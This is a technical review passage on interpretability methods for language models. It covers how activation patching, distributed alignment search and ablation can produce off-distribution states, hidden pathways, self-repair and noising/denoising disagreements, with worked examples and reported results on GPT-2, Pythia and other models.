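A replacement value can be ordinary for one component and still put the network in a state that no input produces, as in the toy network that multiplies two matching signs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that this is hard to avoid when researchers combine parts of two states that ordinary inputs produce. Suppose a layer's state consists of two numbers, and ordinary inputs can put it anywhere on or inside a circle of radius 1 around zero. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). A researcher who takes the first number from the first state and the second number from the second state gets (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the center and therefore outside the circle.

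Mixing is guaranteed to stay within the natural region only if that region contains every combination of the values its numbers take individually. Grant and colleagues prove this and conclude that, among convex regions (those with no gaps or dents), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. When the numbers in a state are correlated, some combinations don't occur, so natural states don't fill such a box.

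Grant and colleagues also measured the effect in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three methods: adding the average difference between two groups of states, rebuilding states with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping part of a state along learned directions. Each method produced a set of states that differed from natural states more than two sets of natural states differed from each other. They stress that this difference alone doesn't make conclusions drawn from these methods wrong.

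### Differences that later layers ignore

Many unnatural states are harmless because later layers treat them like natural ones. In GPT-2 small, each MLP block multiplies the activations of 3,072 neurons by a matrix W to produce the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. At least 3,072 − 768 = 2,304 independent directions of neuron activity therefore have no effect on the block's output. Together they form the matrix's null space. If v lies in the null space, adding it to the neurons' state h changes nothing:

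W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

An unnatural state can also be harmless without a null space. If later layers depend only on whether a number is positive, replacing 3 with 7 doesn't change their output, even if 7 never naturally occurs with the rest of the state.

Whether a difference is harmless also depends on the researcher's claim. A change in the null space can't affect a claim about the block's total output, but it can affect a claim about individual weights, because the products of weights and activations change even though those changes cancel in the sum.

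### A pathway that natural inputs never use

Grant and colleagues call a difference pernicious if it undermines the researcher's claim, for instance by activating a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Their example is a small network that takes in four numbers and has three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

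The network adds up the three units and assigns the input to class A if the total is above zero and to class B otherwise. A researcher tries to turn B into A by adding the average A state minus the average B state, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second input: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
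| B, first input: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second input: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first input, changed: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second input, changed: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network now classifies both B inputs as A. The first input changes class entirely through u₃, which is inactive for every natural input, even though the experiment seems to have found how the network represents the classes.

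If the researcher moves the changed states to the nearest point between the two natural A states, the effect disappears. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the unnatural state caused the effect. But that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A states, and the network doesn't classify it as A either. Mean ablation can have the same problem, because it also averages natural states.

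A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context signal. In natural runs, the network never outputs C unless this signal is above 1. After the intervention on the first B input, a signal above 0.75 is enough to produce C. A researcher who tested only weaker signals would miss this, and testing every context is infeasible.

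### Searching for a direction

Hidden pathways are a greater risk when an algorithm chooses the intervention. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed, looks for the direction along which a model represents some feature, such as which of two names comes first in a sentence. The researcher runs two prompts that differ in the feature and swaps only the number along a direction v of length 1:

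new state = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

Here h is the state on the prompt being run, and h′ is the state on the other prompt. This is the earlier formula for ablating a direction, with the replacement taken from a matched prompt. The algorithm keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts v until the swap makes the model answer as if the feature had its value from the other prompt. Researchers then measure how often the swap produces the expected answer on new prompts.

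Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a direction can pass this test even if the model doesn't use it. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

Suppose a network turns an input x into the hidden state (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. Only h₃ carries the signal, because h₁ doesn't affect the output and h₂ is always zero. A researcher runs the network with x = 1 and replaces the state's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the component from a run with x = 5. The state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2×2 + 1 = 5. This is the correct output for x = 5, even though the swap left h₃ unchanged. The inputs differ along this direction because of h₁, and the swap changes the output through h₂.

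Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. In indirect object identification, attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and name mover heads in later layers use this signal. The layer 8 MLP block lies between these two groups of heads but contributes almost nothing to the task. The researchers ran DAS on this block's neurons and on the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much each swap reduced the logit difference. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

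| What the researchers swapped | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later computation ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three swaps have similar effects. In the MLP block, the effect mostly depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and swapping the whole state slightly favors the right answer. An even more effective direction exists when the block's weights are replaced with random numbers, so the original direction can't be evidence of something the block learned.

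"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For ..." predicts that misleading directions exist in most MLP blocks that lie between two communicating components. The signal passes through the residual stream, so the neurons respond to it, and some of that response falls in the large null space of the MLP's output weights, where it can't affect the output. Other directions of neuron activity can change the output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) only has to combine the two kinds of direction to produce one that appears to carry the signal.

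The block might instead contain two directions that both carry the signal and cancel each other in natural runs. A swap along one of them would then reveal a real representation. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because the directions appear even with random weights and because exact cancellation in so many blocks would be surprising.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activity usually varies along directions that later layers ignore, so a real representation may well include some of these directions. Removing the ignored part could then make a good direction look bad.

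The copying network is an example of this. The direction (0, 0, 1) actually carries the signal. Removing its null-space part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along that vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5. The direction keeps only 20% of its effect and fails the test.

This result depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shorter length. The swap formula requires a vector of length 1, and after rescaling to that length, the output is 5 and the direction passes. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would increase the loss, but by the arithmetic it does not. The misleading direction also passes, because in a network with a single output, both directions leave a multiple of the same vector. The copying network therefore can't be used to check whether the test works. GPT-2's MLP blocks write 768 numbers, so there the test can be used to distinguish directions.

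Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The learned direction in the MLP block made GPT-2 choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues read 4.2% as a failure to find anything, and point out that the logit difference can fall by half without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already defended using the logit difference in their original paper, arguing that several components often share a signal, so one that provides nearly half of the shift is still significant.

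Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to find directions that make GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect again vanished when they removed the ignored part of the direction. But they trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, and Wu and colleagues object that a direction fitted this way may only force one particular answer.

Despite their dispute, both groups give reasons to search in the residual stream. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on names, they also found the signal in the residual stream after layer 8 and hardly any in the MLP block. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because no earlier component can send information past it at that position. It is still unknown how often successful swaps work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, because nobody knows the true mechanism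 in an ordinary model.

### Planting hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by adding hidden pathways to the language models GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one of their two tasks, the model must continue a phrase like "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is". In the other, it must choose between "he" and "she" after a phrase like "The king from Paris said that".

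Each planted unit responds to the state along some direction u in a later layer:

a(x) = max(0, u·x − b)

The researchers set b slightly above the highest value of u·x on any of their prompts, so the unit is inactive on all of them. An intervention that pushes the state further along u can activate it. They planted 24 such units at a time and compared each intervention's result with the units on and off. If the intervention produced the intended answer only with the units on, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations.

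The planted units affected the models in four ways. Some pushed directly toward an answer. Others drove either one existing neuron or 64 of them beyond their usual activity. In the hardest version, they drove 128 neurons but kept each within its natural range, so only the combination was unnatural.

### Distance is a poor warning sign

An obvious way to catch wrong-mechanism successes is to measure how far the changed state lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen scored such methods by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The table shows the lowest and highest averages across models and tasks:

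| Method | Some single neurons leave their natural range | All neurons stay in range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' test | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The distance to the nearest natural state never exceeded 0.62. On the pronoun task it was below 0.5 for every model, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough for a planted pathway to alter the decision, whereas genuine successes often need a larger change.

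Mahalanobis distance measures change in each direction relative to its natural spread, so a small change along a direction that hardly varies counts as large. This measure did well on GPT-2 but badly on Qwen. Grant and colleagues' test isolates the unnatural part of the changed state, adds it to natural states and checks whether the output changes. The test often helped when single neurons left their natural range, but was mostly below chance when they didn't.

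*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. The library flags a replacement if its Mahalanobis distance from natural activity is above 2. It then classifies the flagged replacement as harmless if its effect is less than 10% of the original difference in score between two responses, and as pernicious otherwise. If more than 30% of all components are pernicious, it marks the experiment as unreliable.

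Liu and Chen's results cast doubt on the distance part of this rule. Its cut-off of 2 is also questionable. In the 4,096-dimensional states of the models that Nadaf studied, a typical draw from a bell curve lies about √4,096 = 64 units from the center, so the cut-off would flag nearly every natural state unless the library rescales the distance. The second part of the rule can label a genuine finding as pernicious, because replacing a component that matters should have a large effect.

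### Testing what later layers do

In their own method, Liu and Chen examine later layers instead of the changed state. They first record each later neuron's natural range on prompts that have the same answer the intervention produced, excluding the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end. They then repeat the intervention while clamping these neurons, moving any value outside the range to its nearest edge. If much of the model's preference for the answer disappears, the answer depended on unnatural activity.

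This works well when single neurons leave their range, but partly because of how the researchers defined a wrong-mechanism success. Clamping switches off newly planted silent units almost completely, and their definition is nearly the same. They describe these cases as a sanity check.

In the more informative test, where every neuron stays in range, clamping scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. First projecting the later activity onto patterns found in similar natural runs raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and to 0.85 on Qwen's verb task. On Qwen's pronoun task, no method was reliably better than guessing.

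### Optimization makes the problem worse

Liu and Chen also used the planted pathways to check what DAS finds when a shortcut exists. On the pronoun task, when single neurons left their range, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes got most of their effect from planted units. The share was smaller on the verb task, from under 1% to 7% in GPT-2 and from 17% to 76% in the larger models. They think this is because the models' own signal is stronger on the verb task.

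They also tried a search that could not use the model's real signal, because it excluded the direction DAS had found in the unmodified model and the 32 directions along which natural states vary most. On the pronoun task, this search still produced the intended answer in 8% to 26% of cases, and at least 76% of these successes relied mostly on planted units. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that DAS has found the model's own mechanism.

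Exaggerating a swap can have the same effect even if the direction is right. Liu and Chen applied directions learned in the unmodified Pythia models at up to four times normal strength. On the pronoun task, 39% to 63% of the successes then relied mostly on planted units of the kinds that drive single neurons out of range. Some published experiments multiply features by as much as 15, according to Grant and colleagues.

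One remedy is to penalize unnatural states during the search. For each swap, Grant and colleagues average natural states that already have the intended feature values. Calling this average c and the changed state ĥ, they add the following loss to the one that DAS minimizes:

L = ½‖ĥ − c‖² − ½cos(ĥ, c)

The first term of the loss grows with the distance between the two states, and the second shrinks as their directions align. In a 7-billion-parameter model, giving this loss a small weight brought the changed states closer to natural ones without lowering the success rate. In a small artificial task, a version limited to the relevant directions also produced directions that worked better on classes outside the training set. But Grant and colleagues warn that smaller differences don't rule out hidden pathways, and Liu and Chen's results on distance support this.

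Liu and Chen instead penalized unnatural activity in later layers. On GPT-2's pronoun task, this lowered the success rate of DAS from 94–98% to 87–89%. Nearly all of the successes had relied mostly on planted units of the visible kinds, but with the penalty, under 5% did. The penalty did not fix the restricted search, where at least 92% of the remaining successes on this task still relied on planted units. Liu and Chen tested the penalty only on GPT-2.

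### How common is it in ordinary models?

Planted pathways can show whether a detection method works, but not how often hidden pathways occur naturally, so Liu and Chen also applied clamping to the unmodified models. They counted a success as suspicious if clamping removed more than the model's typical preference for the right answer.

For ordinary interventions, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and none were suspicious in Qwen. The restricted search also produced no suspicious successes in Pythia 6.9B, even when it excluded only the single most variable direction and the original DAS direction and succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks. The model's real signal probably extends beyond the few directions the search had to avoid, as Wu and colleagues would expect.

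Qwen was the exception. On the verb task, about 30% of the restricted search's successes were suspicious when it excluded one or four of the most variable directions (49 of 154 and 47 of 155). When it excluded 32, only 2 of 55 were suspicious. All the suspicious cases arose at the last token and involved normally active neurons that left their range, not silent ones. Liu and Chen call them candidates because they can't confirm that the mechanism was wrong without planted units.

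The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about cases where single neurons leave their range. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes in such cases, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its range. The criterion also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it could miss a pathway through attention. Finally, the low rates don't settle the dispute about MLP blocks, because Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expect fewer misleading directions than inside MLP blocks.

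### From patching to ablation

Most of this evidence comes from patching, in which researchers insert a value to produce a particular answer. They usually use ablation for the opposite purpose, to see which answers the model loses. The geometric argument still applies directly to resample ablation, which also combines parts of two natural states. The null-space argument applies to every kind of ablation, because it doesn't depend on where the inserted value came from.

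Ablation can also activate hidden pathways. In Grant and colleagues' three-unit network, h₃ is 1 for every natural input, so it carries no information about the class. Mean and resample ablation both leave it at 1 and change nothing. Zero ablation removes the constant that keeps u₃ inactive on A inputs. The first A input's total then rises from 0.25 to 1.25, and the entire increase comes through u₃, which natural inputs never activate. A researcher might wrongly conclude that h₃ helps the network distinguish A from B. Nadaf describes zero ablation as off-distribution by construction and recommends checking its results for this kind of problem.

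Liu and Chen did not test zero, mean or optimal ablation, so their rates don't show how often these methods activate hidden pathways. The closest intervention they tested swaps the whole residual stream at one token between matched prompts, which is a form of counterfactual ablation. None of its successes in the unmodified models were suspicious. This is weak evidence about ablating a single head, because the rest of the state stays unchanged and the head's new output may not match it.

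The DAS results also give some reason for caution about optimal ablation, which likewise searches for a value that produces a desired result. A constant can't imitate a signal the way a swapped direction can, but it could still activate the kind of spare mechanism that Li and Janson mention.

Clamping, or forcing neurons back into their natural ranges, might help explain the damage from an ablation. A researcher could ablate a component, clamp later neurons and measure how much performance returns. If most of it returned, abnormal activity in later layers would be a likely cause of the damage. But the ranges would have to come from prompts with all possible answers. Liu and Chen use the ranges for one answer, and clamping to the ranges for the right answer after an ablation could restore that answer by itself. Later layers may also compensate for the clamping, as they can for the ablation,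 which would make the result harder to interpret.

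## Why can an important component look unimportant when it is ablated?

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because other components make up for the loss. In GPT-2 small, three name mover heads copy the right name to the output during indirect object identification, but *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that ablating all three changes the logit difference by only 0.28, from a baseline of 2.57.

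Researchers call this self-repair. Later components receive different input during the same run, so they produce different output. Despite the name, the model's weights stay fixed, and nothing reorganizes as it might in a brain after a lesion.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first known example was the backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found in 2022, eight heads that contribute more when the regular name movers are ablated. They suspected that dropout was the cause, since randomly silencing units during training favors networks with backups.

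In 2023, however, McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. They compared two measures of each layer's importance. The first, the direct effect, is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the predicted token, with every other output held fixed. The second is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the direct effect, although one would expect it to fall by at least as much because ablation also deprives later layers of input.

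"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" found that when an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more. The paper calls this the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the predicted token, also lowered it less after the ablation. At the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

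McGrath and colleagues use two toy networks to show why a small ablation effect is ambiguous. In both, a component x copies the input u, and the output is

y = x + f

In the first network, f is always −x, so the output is always 0 and x never affects it. In the second, f is 0 as long as x equals u, but becomes u if a researcher changes x. Here x normally supplies the whole output, and f fully replaces it when x is set to zero. Setting x to zero therefore changes the output of neither network.

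### Normalization and opposing neurons

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair on ordinary text and ablated single heads instead of whole layers. They defined it as

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3, an effect called self-repair. Researchers have found self-repair in many later heads across several families of models, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the rest of the model more than made up for the ablated head, and the logit rose.

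Part of this repair doesn't involve any other head or MLP block. Just before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a number S proportional to the length of the vector. Ablating a head usually shortens the vector, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything still in the stream counts for more. If nothing else responds to the ablation,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

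For example, suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The logit falls by less than half of the head's contribution because the divisor also changes by 2%.

The size of this effect depends on what replaces the component's output. Rushing and Nanda examined the tokens where one head in Pythia 160M contributed most. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token. Zero ablation can therefore understate a component's importance as well as exaggerate it.

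Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair instead, and they advise treating it as a rough guide.

They also found neurons that normally cancel part of a head's contribution. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron, responding to the head, subtracts 0.7x. Ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the self-repair is 0.7x. This drop matches the head's net contribution, and is an underestimate only if the goal was to measure the head's full direct effect.

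A few neurons often account for much of this repair. In Llama 7B, the most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But different prompts involve different neurons. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

Given all this variation, Rushing and Nanda thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, but they offered a speculative reason to expect it. If each layer improves on a running guess at the next token, a later head may do a job whenever an earlier head has left it undone. They note that the backup heads also copy names on ordinary text without any ablation, which supports the idea. They also note some evidence against it, since some heads with basic jobs, such as continuing a repeated sequence, don't seem to have substitutes.

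### What noising measures

Self-repair is one example of how a component's effect can depend on what the rest of the model is doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that, because of this dependence, noising and denoising measure different quantities. Denoising puts a normal output into a corrupted run and measures the component's own effect. Noising puts a corrupted output into a normal run and measures that effect plus the component's interaction with the rest of the model.

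Take a circuit that outputs 1 if either of two components, A or B, is on. Both are on for the normal prompt and off for the corrupted one.

| Run | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt | on | on | 1 |
| Normal prompt, A noised | off | on | 1 |
| Corrupted prompt, A denoised | on | off | 1 |
| Corrupted prompt | off | off | 0 |

Noising A lowers the output by 1 − 1 = 0. Denoising A raises it by 1 − 0 = 1. The interaction is the normal output, minus the outputs of the two mixed runs, plus the corrupted output:

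interaction = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1

The noising effect is the sum of the own effect and the interaction, 1 + (−1) = 0. B's noising effect is also 0, so a researcher who noises one component at a time will conclude that neither matters. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) points out that most methods for finding circuits rely on noising and so can't fully recover such arrangements. A faithfulness score wouldn't reveal the omission either, because a circuit needs only one of the two connections to reproduce the behavior.

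If the circuit needs both components, the four outputs are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Noising A then has an effect of 1, denoising A has an effect of 0, and the interaction is +1.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, using 1,000 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification. The corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names. These are the averages for five heads, in units of logit difference:

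| Head (layer.head) | Own effect (denoising) | Interaction | Noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover 9.9 | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| Name mover 9.6 | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| Name mover 10.0 | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 |
| Induction head 5.5 | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |

Head 9.9 has the largest own effect in the model but ranks only twelfth under noising. Head 9.6 falls from second to 142nd because noising it improves the model's performance slightly, so a researcher who relied on noising alone would classify the head as harmful.

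Denoising underrates heads 5.5 and 4.11. Head 5.5 ranks second under noising but 19th under denoising, and head 4.11 falls from seventh to 62nd. Both help detect that a name has occurred twice, which is useful only in combination with other heads. A corrupted prompt has no repeated name, so those other heads lack their usual input, and restoring the output of head 5.5 or 4.11 achieves almost nothing.

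The difference between noising and denoising also arises outside the circuits Heimersheim and Nanda used to explain it, in which either component is enough or both are necessary. Two heads that make the right name less likely have positive interactions, as do the heads that detect repetition, which play a very different role, so the sign of the interaction alone doesn't identify what a head does.

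### Larger replacements, larger interactions

A small example shows what determines the size of an interaction. Let a component output m, let the rest of the model supply b, and let the final output be m × b. Suppose m is 3 on the normal prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, while b is 5 and 4. The interaction is

3×5 − 3×4 − 1×5 + 1×4 = 2

The interaction is the change in m times the change in b, or 2 × 1 = 2. Doubling the change in m would double the interaction. If the output were m + b instead, the interaction would be 0 no matter how much m or b changed.

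Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, in general, the interaction equals the change in the component, times the change in what bypasses it, times the average curvature of the later computation. They tested the role of distance by gradually moving the outputs of six heads from their normal values to their corrupted ones, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) likewise found that models respond less linearly to larger changes, though they studied corrupted inputs instead of ablated components.

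The choice of corrupted prompt therefore affects how closely noising and denoising agree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads by each method and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. For indirect object identification, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

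Closely matched prompts reduce this disagreement, but they can also hide components. Swapping the names leaves a repeated name in both prompts, so noising can barely reveal the heads that detect repetition. With swapped names, all four induction heads drop out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the corrupted prompt has unrelated names.

Interactions matter even more when researchers ablate many components at once, as they do to measure faithfulness. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in Wang's circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads added 1.44 to the logit difference while the circuit was intact, but lowered it by 1.08 once the circuit's outputs had been replaced. Because their contribution depends on the state of the circuit, ablating them once cannot give a single value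 for it.

### Searching for dormant backups

A backup that contributes nothing in the intact model is especially hard to find. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that such a component can look exactly like an irrelevant one in its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. The paper's remedy is to ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the components it might replace:

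score = effect with the main components removed − effect in the intact model

A large positive score means the candidate matters more once the main components are gone. The researchers removed GPT-2 small's three name movers and ranked the remaining heads by this score. A documented backup scored higher than another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, slightly worse than guessing. The scores therefore depended on which heads were removed, not just on the amount of damage.

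To check that the heads they found were doing the repair, the researchers ablated the name movers again while freezing those heads at their normal outputs. The logit difference dropped sharply. Ablating the name movers and the documented backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found less uniform results. Of the eight documented backups, four behave much like name movers, but three of those four had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Another backup, head 10.2, raised the logit difference by 0.05 with the name movers present and by 0.31 without them. Head 11.2 went from lowering it by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. The studies' results may differ because *Conditional Co-Ablation* set heads to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues inserted outputs from corrupted prompts. The studies also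 used different measures of the effect.

Some redundancy appears whichever replacement is used. Vaidyanathan and colleagues mean-ablated two early MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on a task where the model must complete a year. Ablating one block lowered the score by 0.374 and ablating the other lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate drops. With resampling, the excess was 0.194.

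### Ablation as a dose

These experiments compare a normal run with an ablated one, so they can't show whether a backup switches on when a component is missing or responds gradually to any change to it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* by changing a component in steps.

Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the correct answer.

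They describe any change to such a neuron as a dose on a signed scale. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal value. A dose of −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement, and 0 puts it halfway between, where it favors neither verdict. If a researcher inserts the value v, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the average of the normal and opposite values, and Δ is the opposite value minus the normal one.

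Suppose a neuron's value is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. For the true statement, m is 4 and Δ is −4:

| Inserted value | Dose |
|---|---|
| 6 (normal) | 2(4 − 6)/(−4) = +1 |
| 4 (halfway) | 2(4 − 4)/(−4) = 0 |
| 2 (opposite) | 2(4 − 2)/(−4) = −1 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | 2(4 − 0)/(−4) = −2 |

Zero ablation pushes the neuron past its value on the opposite input, so it supplies unusually strong evidence that the statement is false rather than removing the evidence that it is true. On the false partner, the normal value is 2 and the opposite value is 6, so Δ is +4. Setting the neuron to zero there is a dose of +2, which doubles its normal signal.

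Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the dataset contains equal numbers of true and false statements, but not for every pair. For example, if the mean is 4 and a pair has values of 4.5 and 4.1, the midpoint is 4.3 and Δ is −0.4, so the dose is 2(4.3 − 4)/(−0.4) = −1.5. When a neuron barely distinguishes two statements, a small shift counts as a large dose. In Ahmad's data, mean ablation produced doses as large as 5.1 in either direction.

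When resampling from the same balanced dataset, the other statement has the same truth value about half the time, so the dose is near +1 and little changes. Otherwise, the dose is near −1. With all three methods, the data determine the dose, and it differs from prompt to prompt.

### Opposition that was already there

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later parts of the network responded to each dose. They set the core to the chosen dose and recorded the model's preference for the right verdict. Next, they gave one later direction the value it would have had on the partner statement, with the partner's core changed by the mirror-image dose. The resulting loss of preference was that direction's contribution, E. For doses between −1 and +1, they found that

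E = own + γλ

Here "own" is a constant and γ (gamma) is the slope. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight because it opposes the core, and a direction with a positive slope is a relay.

A counterweight might have an own value of 1 and a slope of −3. In a normal run, it contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so it works against the right verdict. It contributes 1 at a dose of 0 and 4 at a dose of −1. The same rule produces all three values, and the ablation only reduces opposition that was already present. A researcher who saw only the first two values might wrongly conclude that the ablation had recruited a backup.

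A backup that switched on would instead contribute a constant amount until the core's signal had fallen far enough, and then contribute more. To check for this, the researchers fitted lines to the results at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the results at +½ and −½. The predictions were typically off by 9% of the direction's full range. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

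They also applied the method to GPT-2 small, changing name mover heads 9.6 and 9.9. Seven of the ten later heads in the published circuit followed the linear rule, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, which lowers the logit of whichever name the model is about to predict, had a slope of −0.886, seven times as steep as the next steepest.

The backup heads had much shallower slopes. Heads 11.2 and 10.2 had the steepest of these, at −0.127 and −0.084. They were also the two backups whose contributions grew most when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 hardly responded in either study. The two research groups measured different quantities but largely agree on which backups respond.

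Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, a fixed opposition that ablation releases, but their evidence covers a narrower range of cases. The linear rule fails beyond a dose of −1, where the responses level off, so it doesn't cover zero ablation in the example above. In GPT-2 small, mean ablation also fell outside the range on 8% of pairs for head 9.9 and on 40% for head 9.6. The doses of +½ and −½ lie between doses used to fit the lines, so predicting the responses to them shows that the response is smooth but can't rule out a gentle curve.

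Ahmad and colleagues selected directions whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so 52 to 16 is not an estimate of how common counterweights are in general. Apart from GPT-2, they studied only true-or-false verdicts at a single token. They also acknowledge that a component could contribute nothing normally and switch on only after an ablation, like the perfectly dormant backup in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Their experiments don't rule this out.

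### One cause or several

The dose scale explains some of the variation that led Rushing and Nanda to expect several causes. If each resampled output is a different random dose, the amount of repair will vary even when every later component follows a fixed rule.

It can't explain repair by normalization, however. Rushing and Nanda still observed self-repair when they ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia 160M, where no later head or MLP block could respond. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the changes they checked. Both findings can be right for their own interventions, because Ahmad and colleagues exchanged values between closely matched statements, which need not shorten the residual stream as removing a head usually does.

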